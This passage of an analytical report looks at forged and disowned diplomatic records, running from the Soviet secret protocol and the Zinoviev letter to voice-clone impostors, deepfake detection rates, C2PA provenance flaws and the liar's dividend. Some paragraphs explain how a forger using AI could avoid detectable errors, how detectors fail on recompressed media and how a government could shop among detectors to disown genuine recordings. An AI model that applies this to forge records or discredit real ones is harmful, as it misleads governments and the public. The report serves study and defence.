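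Soviet experts cited Molotov's signature in German on the German version as a sign of forgery, though diplomats sometimes signed that way as a courtesy. When analysis kept supporting the copies' authenticity, Moscow argued instead that copies proved nothing and that the archives held no originals. Khavkin quotes a senior party official who recalled Mikhail Gorbachev telling a 1987 Politburo meeting that he could not take political responsibility for admitting the protocols until he saw the originals.

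The microfilms were good evidence that the protocol was genuine. Lev Bezymensky, a Soviet journalist and historian, examined them in Bonn and found that whoever made them had worked in a hurry, photographing papers of different dates in no particular order. The protocol came between a Spanish-German agreement of 1937 and some loose pages about the Moscow show trials, so a forger would have had to insert it among these papers without leaving a trace.

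In June 1989 the Congress of People's Deputies, a new and partly free Soviet parliament, set up a commission on the pact. Heiki Lindpere (2009), in *Molotov-Ribbentrop Pact*, gives an insider's account of its work, as an adviser to its Estonian members. On 23 December its draft resolution fell 60 votes short. Overnight, officials from the Foreign Ministry produced a new document, and the next morning the commission's chairman, Alexander Yakovlev, gave the deputies five reasons to believe in the protocol:

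- A handover note of April 1946 recorded one of Molotov's aides passing the original to another.
- The government held typed Russian copies from Molotov's time at the Foreign Ministry.
- Molotov's signature on the photographed protocol matched the one on the non-aggression treaty.
- The protocol and the treaty came from the same typewriter.
- A map with Stalin's signature showed the same division of territory.

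This time the resolution passed with 1,435 votes, 313 more than it needed. Lawyers had advised Yakovlev to avoid the word "authentic", which they thought applied only to an original. So the deputies declared instead that the evidence, including "the compliance of later events with the protocol", proved that the two governments had signed it. The originals were found in Communist Party files less than three years later, in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved (The Independent's *Pact unearthed* (1992)).

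The commission could not trust its own records either. Lindpere reports that the official transcript of its session on 19 July contained remarks that nobody had made, and that the Estonian deputy Edgar Savisaar used sound recordings to challenge it. In December members learned that the only signed copy of their findings was in a safe. Some planned to leak the text to the press so that nobody could replace it with another, but they received their copies before a leak became necessary.

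Stalin's troops brought the Baltic states under Soviet rule, and the denial helped keep up the legal story that justified it. The admission undermined that story when all three countries were already demanding independence, which they regained in 1991. Lindpere calls the vote the biggest victory for Estonian diplomacy since the Second World War, but complains that Moscow treated it as a political declaration without legal consequences. He is hardly neutral, but his complaint is plausible because the resolution mentions no duty to let the Baltic states go.

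### Timing, custody and the telltale errors

| Record | How long the truth took | The event at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Zinoviev letter | No final proof; first official doubts 10 days after publication | Election, 4 days after publication |
| Niger papers | Up to 5 weeks after the IAEA received them | Invasion of Iraq, 13 days after exposure |
| Qatar quotations | Denial within 45 minutes; first report of US findings after 13 days | Break in relations, 12 days after the hack |
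| Zimmermann telegram | 2 days | US declaration of war, 34 days after the admission |
| Secret protocol | 41 years after the US published it | Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, 49 years before the admission |

Quick denial or exposure did not protect anyone by itself. Qatar disowned the quotations within the hour and the IAEA exposed the Niger papers before the war, yet the governments that benefited carried on. All three forgeries seem to have served people who had already made up their minds, or nearly so. The Zimmermann telegram probably changed more minds than any of them, but only after its author had confirmed it. No leader in the five cases had only minutes to decide, as Pakistan's president seemed to when a hoax caller reached him in 2008.

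Of the three forgeries, only the Niger papers had content that clearly showed they were fake. Rakovsky's objections to the wording of the Zinoviev letter did not discredit it. Its weakness was its chain of custody, the history of who held it from its creation to its publication, because officials had only a copy from an intelligence station. The Qatar quotations also had a broken chain of custody, but the break was harder to see because they appeared on the real website, whose computers had been hacked.

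A record's content is an unreliable test of whether it is genuine. Molotov's German signature made a genuine record look false, while the Zinoviev letter, which was probably forged, matched Soviet usage well enough for Chamberlain to defend it. A missing original is no more reliable as a test. It was a good reason to doubt the letter in 1924, but in 1987 Gorbachev used it as an excuse to doubt a real protocol. Other evidence distinguished the two cases. The protocol matched later events and the Soviet state's own files, and nobody has found comparable support for the letter.

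A forger with a current AI system would probably avoid the mistakes that CNN described in the Niger papers. The names of past foreign ministers and the date when a military government fell are public, so a system with web search could quickly catch both errors. With a sample of the president's signature, it could also produce a better forgery than a childish scrawl. It would have more trouble with details that are not public, such as how a ministry numbers its letters or who receives copies. The IAEA compared the papers with Niger's real correspondence, and a forger who had never seen any would still have to guess at such details.

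AI would also weaken two of Yakovlev's five proofs, because anyone with a good scan of the non-aggression treaty could now copy its typeface and Molotov's signature into a convincing image of a protocol. But the 1946 handover note was in the Soviet Foreign Ministry's own files, so an outsider would have had to get into the archive to plant it. Files on networked computers are easier to get into than that archive was, as the hackers in Qatar showed.

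## How good are AI forgeries, and can they be told from the real thing?

People accept a good voice clone almost as readily as a genuine recording. *VIPBench* (2026), which presents a collection of recordings for testing how people recognise speakers, reports results from 1,290 English-speaking listeners. Each listener heard two recordings in a row and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When both were real recordings of one speaker, listeners said yes about 69 per cent of the time. When the second was an AI clone of that speaker, they said yes about 59 per cent of the time. They also wrongly matched real recordings of two different people about 26 per cent of the time.

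The clones were therefore only about ten percentage points less convincing than the people they imitated. Listeners also rejected almost a third of the true matches, so an official who hung up whenever a voice sounded slightly wrong would hang up on many real colleagues.

People do little better when asked directly whether a voice is artificial. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that participants recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. This hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine recordings that people call fake, because someone who calls every recording fake will catch every forgery.

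*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested only 22 people, about 41 per cent of whom had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes. Each judged whether the voices in 16 recordings of scam phone calls were AI or human, and 37.5 per cent of the 352 judgments were correct. Participants labelled human voices as AI about as often as they labelled AI voices as AI, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They probably scored below half because they tended to answer "human".

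Most earlier experiments were more encouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews them and reports that in many, listeners were 60 to 80 per cent accurate. But in one, participants who knew a university professor's voice correctly identified a clone of it only 37 per cent of the time, so knowing a colleague's voice may protect officials less than they expect. Another found that native speakers are better at detecting clones in their own language, an advantage diplomats often lack.

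Better training might help people detect forgeries, but the evidence for voices is poor. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that a brief course changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not improve their answers. Geissler and colleagues had more success with training on pictures. Forgers do not need expensive tools. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used cheap cloning software and small samples of speech, and listeners still leaned towards calling the clones human.

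### Detectors in the laboratory and in use

Detection software does very well on fakes that researchers prepare, but it can do worse on videos from the internet. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that one video detector reached an AUC of about 99 per cent on controlled test sets, but 80 to 81 per cent on WildDeepfake, a set of videos collected from the internet. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 50 per cent is guesswork and 100 per cent is perfect.

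The drop can be much larger. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, gathered from social media and from users of a detection service. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was lower than in earlier tests by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. After a fall of that size, a detector that had scored almost perfectly would do little better than chance.

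Commercial products did better on this material, but human forensic analysts were more accurate. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report that the leading commercial detector scored 82 per cent, while three open-source models adapted to the new data scored 61 to 69 per cent. They raised a simple open-source model to 81 per cent by choosing better training settings, so some of the gap between laboratory and real-world scores came from poor tuning, which can be fixed.

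Errors caused by poor copies are harder to fix. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of image detectors, cites studies in which detectors lost accuracy on resized or recompressed images. Messaging apps routinely alter photographs in these ways, so a leaked image of an agreement may well have been resized or recompressed before it reaches investigators.

When fakes are rare, even an excellent detector can flag more genuine recordings than fake ones. Suppose a foreign ministry checks 10,000 recordings, of which ten are fake, with a detector that correctly classifies 99 per cent of both fake and genuine recordings. It will probably flag all ten fakes, but also about 100 genuine recordings, so about ten of every eleven flagged recordings will be genuine. A detector that is right only 82 per cent of the time will flag about eight fakes and 1,800 genuine recordings, so less than half of one per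 cent of the recordings it flags will be fake.

The same tools are far more useful when officials already have a reason for suspicion. If half of the recordings they submit are fake, 99 per cent of those the better detector flags will be fake. But a government that wants to disown a genuine recording can try several detectors and cite one that calls it fake. If five detectors each wrongly flag 18 per cent of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will flag a particular genuine recording is 63 per cent. Real detectors share many of their mistakes, so the true figure is probably lower, though still high enough to make the tactic worth trying.

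### Impostors on the line

An official on a live call can question the person they hear, which participants in the listening experiments could not do. This is roughly what saved Senator Ben Cardin in September 2024, when he chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. He joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. According to a notice from the Senate's security office, the caller asked politically loaded questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The imitation of Kuleba's face and voice was good enough, but Cardin found the questions out of character and ended the call. The State Department confirmed that the real Kuleba had not been on it.

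In June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. According to a State Department cable that became public in July, the impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, and left voicemails for at least two of the targets. The account's display name looked like an official State Department email address. Signal encrypts messages so that outsiders cannot read them, but users choose their own display names, so the encryption did not show who was writing. American officials called the attempt unsuccessful and not very sophisticated, but did not explain publicly what had exposed it.

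Criminals have had more success with the same techniques. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes an AI imitation of Singapore's prime minister that appeared on a Zoom call and thanked the victim for his time. The victim lost US$3.8 million in the fraud.

An impostor may not need a convincing face. *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 two Russian pranksters, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, posed as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, in a 17-minute video call with three of OpenAI's national security staff. They never showed a face, according to *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026) by 红星新闻, which interviewed the pair. A real Ukrainian official in San Francisco had believed the pranksters and vouched for them. *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be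 Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports that he offered to arrange the meeting. Because someone they could trust had made the introduction, the OpenAI staff had little reason to examine a blank screen for signs of forgery.

One of the three, asked about selling Ukraine AI for offensive military use, said that OpenAI wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can with Ukraine", though perhaps not immediately. OpenAI investigated the call and concluded that it was a prank, but the pair published their recording anyway. The recording is good evidence of what one manager was willing to say, but it cannot prove a promise to Ukraine, because nobody on the call represented Ukraine, and it does not show that he could commit the company. A hoax recording may also be incomplete. When the same two men published a call with the chairman of the US Federal Reserve in 2023, the Fed said that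 the video appeared to have been edited, according to 红星新闻.

### Two forged texts from 2026

In late September 2026 critics of Gilberto Teodoro, the Philippine defence secretary, began to talk about compromising letters from him to an officer at the US embassy in Manila. Images of two letters appeared in October. In one, Teodoro supposedly wrote that a clash in which a Chinese coast guard crewman clubbed a Filipino sailor had "achieved expected outcomes". In the other, he supposedly discussed buying American fighter jets and recommended a company for a minerals project. His critics could circulate the letters as proof that he served Washington. His ministry called them fake from the start.

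Powell (2026), in *A Conspiracy Made in China*, found identical signatures on both letters. Handwritten signatures vary, so this is a strong sign of copying unless Teodoro's office stamps its letters with a stored signature. Powell also noticed missing articles and odd phrases, such as "a batch of reliable contractors", that match set expressions in Chinese official writing. He concludes that the author probably wrote for Beijing, but admits that nobody may ever be certain. Powell directs SeaLight, a project that tracks China's activities at sea, and he is plainly hostile to Beijing. His phrase-by-phrase comparison is still fairly persuasive about the author's first language, but it doesn't show who gave the order.

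A more dangerous forgery, close to a faked secret agreement, followed on 1 December. An anonymous user of the blogging site Medium posted a supposed transcript, in Japanese with an English translation, of a phone call on 16 October between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In it, they planned to keep Ukraine fighting until at least 2029 and to cut Russia off from Kaliningrad and Crimea. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, reported that the account had no other posts and, two days later, only 16 followers.

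Pro-war Telegram channels picked up the transcript at 9.14 pm Moscow time on 2 December. Both big Russian state news agencies published stories within 13 minutes, and Telegram users wrote more than 1,900 posts about it in just over three hours, according to *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript* (Lisova, 2026). The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, condemned the two leaders that evening. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, conceded that the text might be fake but still raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

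The forgery was careless. The Japanese version got Burnham's name wrong, and the English version contained the phrase "We must make ensure". The French government pointed out that an accompanying image dated the call to 2008, according to The News International's *Russia summons UK and French ambassadors over 'fake' Burnham-Macron Ukraine call transcript* (2026). Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov spoke of a leaked recording, but Teige's *Kremlin Pushes Fake Macron–Burnham Call* (2026) notes that no audio came with the post. British officials told the Financial Times that the two leaders had not spoken on that date.

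Britain and France said in a joint statement on 4 December that the call had never happened (Prime Minister's Office, *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace*, 2026). Xinhua's *Britain, France deny purported phone call over Ukraine conflict* (2026) reports that Downing Street also said it publishes readouts of all the prime minister's calls with other leaders. These readouts helped journalists because they existed before anyone had a reason to doctor them. They would not convince a determined sceptic, who could say that two leaders plotting to prolong a war would have kept the call out of the published record.

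Russia was not persuaded and summoned both ambassadors. According to The New Indian Express' *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026), Lavrov said he had "all grounds to believe the transcript is authentic", but offered no evidence. Xinhua's *Paris et Londres démentent l'existence d'un prétendu appel téléphonique* (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he did not believe the denials and that the leaders' supposed words made negotiations with them very hard to imagine.

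Russian officials knew about the risk of forgery. Lenta.ru's *В МИД предупредили Запад о последствиях создания дипфейков с Лавровым и Захаровой* (2026) reports that a week earlier one of them had warned the West of serious consequences if it made deepfakes of Lavrov and Zakharova. Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia's fake transcript of a call* (2026) offers a simple explanation for why they believed the transcript anyway. Sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that consultants working for the presidential administration wrote it. One theory is that Moscow wanted a reason to shut Europe out of the peace talks. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits how quickly officials reacted. If their account is right, better detection would have made no difference to the Kremlin, though it might have helped other governments and the Russian public.

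Neither forgery required AI, and the bad English in both suggests that the forgers didn't use a current language model, or used one badly.

### What a signed recording can prove

Instead of looking for signs of forgery, the maker of a genuine recording can attach evidence of where it came from. This is called provenance data, and the main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology, camera and media companies. With a photograph, it works as follows:

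1. The camera computes a hash of the image and lists facts about it, such as the camera model, the time and the settings.
2. The camera signs the hash and the list with a secret key. A certificate, which is a signed statement from an organisation that vouches for keys, links the matching public key to the manufacturer or another named signer.
3. If someone crops or retouches the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a signed description of the change and a link to the earlier data.
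4. A viewer's software computes the hash again, checks the signatures with the public keys, and checks that the certificates come from organisations on its list of trusted issuers.

If every check succeeds, the viewer knows which company's device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. This is a large improvement on the data ordinary cameras attach to pictures, which anyone can change without leaving a trace, as heise's *Photo news* explains. But the signature usually identifies a device rather than the person holding it, and the time may come from a clock the owner set. The signature also cannot show that the scene was real. The images of the Teodoro letters were photographs of computer screens, and a C2PA camera would have put a valid signature on them. Some cameras record how far away each part of the scene was, which might expose a photograph of a face on a screen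 but would not help with a letter, since a real letter is also flat.

Provenance data is also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's signature, and many websites and apps remove the data when users upload a picture. As long as most genuine recordings lack provenance data, its absence doesn't show that a recording is forged. This matters especially for leaks, because a person who secretly records a minister has good reason not to sign the file. A genuine leak will therefore usually lack the data, just as a forged one would.

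A device can also sign a false image. In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera through a software update. Soon afterwards a photographer who writes as Horshack showed that the camera could put a valid signature on a fraudulent image. Nikon paused the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Cameras that had the update but had not reconnected to Nikon's online service kept signing pictures. Online verification tools accepted those pictures because the standard procedure did not check for revoked certificates, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. A tool that did check would have rejected honest photographers' pictures along with the fraudulent ones.

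Governments benefit most from digitally signing what they publish themselves, such as a video of a signing ceremony or the text of a readout. If a ministry signed everything it released, an unsigned "official" video would look suspicious. The ministry would still have to protect its secret key as carefully as its website, because anyone who stole the key could issue statements that pass every check.

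### Records that have to agree

A real call between two leaders leaves traces in many places. Each side has a schedule, a log of the secure line, notes by aides and perhaps an interpreter, and instructions sent to embassies afterwards. A language model can easily write a hundred documents that agree with one another, but the forger would also have to plant matching entries in archives controlled by several separate organisations. One wrong detail, such as notes attributed to an aide who was on leave that day, may expose the whole set.

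The number of copies matters little if they all come from one source. Meduza found that Russia's two state news agencies both cited the same war correspondent for the Macron-Burnham transcript. He had relied on the anonymous post. The 1,900 messages on Telegram added no further evidence that the call had happened.

Matching records are also more convincing when the parties keeping them have different interests. Britain and France hold separate files, but Russia had accused both of them, so a suspicious listener could dismiss their joint denial as each covering for the other. Matching records of a promise between Washington and Beijing are more convincing because either government would often gain by exposing a false entry in the other's records.

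## How much does cheap forgery weaken a promise?

Cheap forgery makes genuine records less convincing, and a leader may find a promise easier to break if they can call the record of it fake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much less convincing a record can become. Survey experiments give some idea of what a leader gains by denying a genuine record and how voters punish broken commitments.

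### What one recording proves

Suppose a recording surfaces in which a leader admits to a secret AI deal with a rival power. Beforehand, an observer put the chance of such a deal at 10 per cent. If the deal exists, a genuine recording has a 20 per cent chance of surfacing. A forged one surfaces with probability *f*, whether or not the deal exists, and the observer cannot tell the two apart by listening. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

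If there is no deal, only a forgery can surface, so the probability of a recording is *f*. If there is a deal, a genuine recording surfaces in 20 per cent of cases and a forgery may still surface in the other 80 per cent, so the probability is 0.2 + 0.8*f*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the deal exists, given that a recording has surfaced, is:

0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8*f*) ÷ [0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8*f*) + 0.9 × *f*]

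When *f* is 1 per cent, the result is 0.0208 ÷ (0.0208 + 0.0090), or about 70 per cent. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 10,000 imagined cases, 1,000 with a deal and 9,000 without.

| Chance of a forgery (*f*) | Recordings where a deal exists | Recordings where none exists | Chance that the deal is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%: forgery is rare | 208 | 90 | 208 ÷ 298 = 70% |
| 15%: forgery is common | 320 | 1,350 | 320 ÷ 1,670 = 19% |
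| 0.5%: only a stolen key can fake a record | 204 | 45 | 204 ÷ 249 = 82% |

The same recording can therefore be strong evidence of a deal or almost none. For this observer, the recording makes the deal more likely than not only if *f* is below about 2.4 per cent. The last row assumes that genuine records of this kind always carry a digital signature and that everyone knows it. That could be true of a government's official recordings but is unlikely to be true of a leak. Signing raises the observer's belief in the deal by 12 percentage points if forgery is rare and by 63 if it is common.

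Even with *f* at 15 per cent, an observer who already saw an even chance of a deal would be 68 per cent sure of it after hearing the recording. Common forgery therefore protects a leader best against people who did not already suspect a deal.

The chance that a forgery surfaces, *f*, depends on both what it costs to make one and whether anyone wants to release it. Cost still matters a lot. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that courts, banks and newspapers built many of their procedures for a world in which certain proofs were informative because they were expensive to fabricate. In the example, that world corresponds to an *f* near 1 per cent.

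### The liar's dividend

The observer's belief depends on their estimate of *f*, which may be far from the true value. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) called the benefit a liar can gain from this the liar's dividend, and pointed out that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. They also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused fakes a recording that appears to contradict the real one.

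One example of a forgery is a fake audio clip, supposedly from the 2018 Helsinki summit, in which President Trump promises Vladimir Putin not to act if Russia interferes with certain NATO allies. The possibility of forgery also lets people dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a problem called the liar's dividend. If Trump had made such a promise and a genuine clip had leaked, he could have called it a deepfake, and with no note-takers in the room, few people could have contradicted him.

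Leaders were already dismissing evidence as forged before good deepfakes were common. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". It also cites Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

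Schiff and colleagues measured the dividend with five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched one of four real incidents in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, were no longer active. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true in one version and blamed political opponents in another.

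Among participants who read about the incident, a false denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when it appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

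Denying a video worked much less well. Two of the experiments included videos, and only one of their four comparisons showed a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. That gain came from the version blaming opponents, in an experiment held just after the November 2022 elections.

Most AI promises exist as text, so the larger effects found for text seem more relevant. Scott Bessent's television interview about human control of military AI would be harder to disown as a fake than a written readout. But the texts in the experiments were short news reports with no signed original behind them, and a treaty in an archive should be much harder to deny. The difference between text and video may also be smaller than it looks, because a politician denying a text only had to say the story was false, whereas one denying a video had to claim it was a deepfake. Tools for faking video have improved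 greatly since 2022, so video probably offers less protection against false denials now.

The dividend may not be new either. In their third experiment, with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared a false claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The false claim outperformed the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liars may therefore gain little from the existence of fakes beyond what they always gained from lying. The results would also fit if plain denials work better now that everyone has heard of fakes.

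It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. In the fifth experiment, 44 per cent of participants who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who saw a denial. Three earlier experiments, which measured belief less precisely, found no significant change. The denials may have worked because some people like a politician who fights back.

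This evidence comes from Americans judging remarks by retired politicians minutes after reading about them. A secret deal on AI would be far more serious, and a government could repeat its denial for weeks while others rebutted it. Researchers know less about countries where people have little trust in institutions. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, argues that mere allegations of deepfakes encourage people to reject genuine information, but notes that few researchers have studied public reactions in fragile states.

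### Do voters punish a broken commitment?

A denial helps a leader only if the truth would have hurt them. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) provided the first direct evidence that it would. His survey experiments compared a leader who stayed out of a foreign crisis with one who made a threat and then backed down. People judged the leader who backed down more harshly, even though neither had fought. The penalty grew with the level of escalation, and politically active citizens were especially likely to impose it. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated four well-known foreign policy experiments, including one on audience costs, in seven democracies, including Brazil and Japan, and found that the results generalised well.

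Critics have questioned the size of the penalty for backing down, the reason for it and whether it exists outside surveys. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, question its size because Tomz did not compare the support a leader loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. A leader who expects to lose more support by fighting will back down anyway. They measured presidential approval after every outcome, including war, and found that the penalty can still be large enough to make a threat credible.

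Tomz thought that citizens punish empty threats because they care about their country's or leader's international reputation. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment that casts doubt on this. In it, Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, although they had no stake in those countries' reputations. This is mildly encouraging for AI agreements because it suggests that people abroad may think less of a leader who breaks a promise.

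The most damaging criticism comes from historical evidence. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats so clear that they couldn't back down. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to use it.

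Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid empty threats, so historians seldom see the punishment. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The surveys probably show that people dislike inconsistency when a researcher draws their attention to it. Voters outside a survey have much else to think about, and they would surely punish a leader less for breaking an obscure clause on AI testing.

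Nearly all this evidence concerns threats to use force, whereas an AI agreement is usually a promise to refrain from something. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) argues that if the public values consistency between words and deeds, it should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. Patell and Guest's doubt about whether voters would punish a broken promise to a rival still applies.

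The other government must also expect the punishment, or the promise will not reassure it. Historians have found that Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, even though John F. Kennedy's televised speech should have shown him that Kennedy could not easily retreat. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested for this expectation among 1,404 Americans, who imagined a country that threatened to remove a US base by force and then did nothing. They expected its leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had made no threat.

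The expected drop was about the same for a dictatorship as for a democracy, which matters for promises between Washington and Beijing. But *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn how its leader's foreign policy has turned out. Participants judging an imaginary dictatorship may not have considered this. Experiments in China and Russia, which Takei and colleagues cite, suggest that people there do disapprove of empty threats once they know about them, but a censor can stop them from finding out.

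### How an easy denial weakens a promise in advance

A leader keeps a promise when the audience cost *c* of breaking it is larger than the gain *g*. Now suppose that the leader can break the promise and call the record of it a forgery. The audience believes the denial with probability *d*. If it does not, the leader pays *c* plus an extra penalty *l* for lying. The expected cost of breaking the promise and denying it is then:

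(1 − *d*) × (*c* + *l*)

Suppose a leader would gain 70 by breaking a promise but lose 100 if everyone knew about it. If no denial would be believed, the leader keeps the promise. If a denial has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding and lying carries no extra penalty, the expected loss falls to 60 and the leader gains by breaking the promise. If a failed denial adds a penalty of 50 for lying, the expected loss is 90 and the leader keeps the promise.

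The penalty for lying therefore matters as much as the quality of the forgeries, and the one relevant experiment suggests it may be small. In their second experiment, Schiff and colleagues showed some participants a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim. The claim alone had raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, a borderline result, and the fact-check removed that gain. But the exposed liars ended up about as popular as politicians who had said nothing, so a leader in that position would have little to lose by lying.

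The other government can do this calculation before it signs anything. It rarely knows exactly what the leader would gain by cheating, but it can see that an easy denial makes cheating worthwhile for more leaders. It will therefore expect the promise to fail more often and offer less in return. Snyder and Borghard make a similar point about vague threats, which give less bargaining power if the opponent foresees the loophole. Recordings may also discourage lying in the first place, and a leader who no longer fears being exposed by one has less reason to be careful. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) cites the philosopher Regina Rini's view of recordings as "epistemic backstops", which correct false testimony and make people less willing to give it.

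Separate survey experiments support the claims that people punish leaders who back down and that false denials can win back some support after a scandal. But none of them tested what happens when a leader breaks a promise to another state and then calls the record fake. The final step in the argument, that other governments foresee the denial and trust the promise less from the start, is an inference. It follows from the model if leaders and their rivals think ahead, but Khrushchev's example suggests that they don't always.

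Even in theory, the other government knows what it was promised, so easy forgery mainly weakens promises that rely on tying hands, where a government would be penalized for backing out. It does little further damage to promises that are already easy to escape, such as the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

### The case that institutions can cope

Gavin Wilde, who worked on Russia at the US National Security Council, argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025) that the solution to deepfakes is better institutional safeguards rather than digital ones. He accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise. But he thinks people have always trusted recordings and documents because an archive had kept them or a newspaper had checked them, and because they knew someone would answer for a mistake, not just because of how the material looked or sounded.

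Anyone with a typewriter could forge a letter, and people were doctoring photographs long before computers. Diplomacy survived because institutions checked documents, as the IAEA did with the Niger papers. The podcast episode *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) covers centuries of earlier fakery and what deepfakes did, or failed to do, in the 2024 elections.

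The measured effects also partly support the view that the fears are exaggerated. Schiff and colleagues note that some scholars argue false stories make up only a small part of what most people read and that a single one rarely persuades anybody. Several of their own results should also reassure diplomats. Most denials of video failed, a fact-check removed the gain from a false denial, and a single false claim did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing.

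The Bayesian example helps reconcile the two views. An institution that checks a recording before vouching for it lowers the chance that a forgery gets through. A realistic *f* may be 15 per cent for a recording posted by an anonymous account, but closer to 1 per cent for one that a newspaper has traced to the person who made it. The observer should believe the newspaper's recording far more readily, even if the two sound equally good.

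But this works only if people trust the institution. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that a certificate of authenticity is meaningless to citizens who distrust its issuer, and that the institutions people rely on to judge authenticity are eroding. Digital signatures have the same weakness, because an audience that distrusts the foreign ministry will not be reassured by a signature made with the ministry's key. Distrust is therefore no reason to prefer signatures to institutions.

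How much institutions can help depends on who the forger wants to mislead. The governments that negotiated a deal hardly need help, because they remember it. Chesney and Citron expect the intelligence agencies of the most capable states to judge a suspicious recording sensibly, but warn that many states have no such agencies. A small ally that hears a recording of its protector trading away its interests may be able to do little more than ask the protector, who would deny it whether or not the recording was real.

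Wilde's argument is most convincing for courts and legislative committees, which can take months, call witnesses and demand the original. A new government is also well placed if its predecessor kept a complete file. If the predecessor took no notes, as at Helsinki, the new government has no institutional record to consult.

The public is the hardest group to protect. Most people see only a headline or a clip, not the file behind it, and many will form a view before a newspaper or a court finishes checking. Chesney and Citron describe how a forger could use this during a summit. A well-timed fake could inflame opinion so badly that a government would find it too politically risky to announce an agreement, even if its negotiators knew the recording was false. If a newspaper exposed the fake a week later, it would be too late to affect the summit.

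Institutions are also least reliable when a government wants to disown its own promise, since it controls the archive, the press office and many of the officials who could confirm what it agreed to. The Soviet government could deny the secret protocol of 1939 for so long partly because it held the Soviet originals.

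## How do states prove in law what they agreed?

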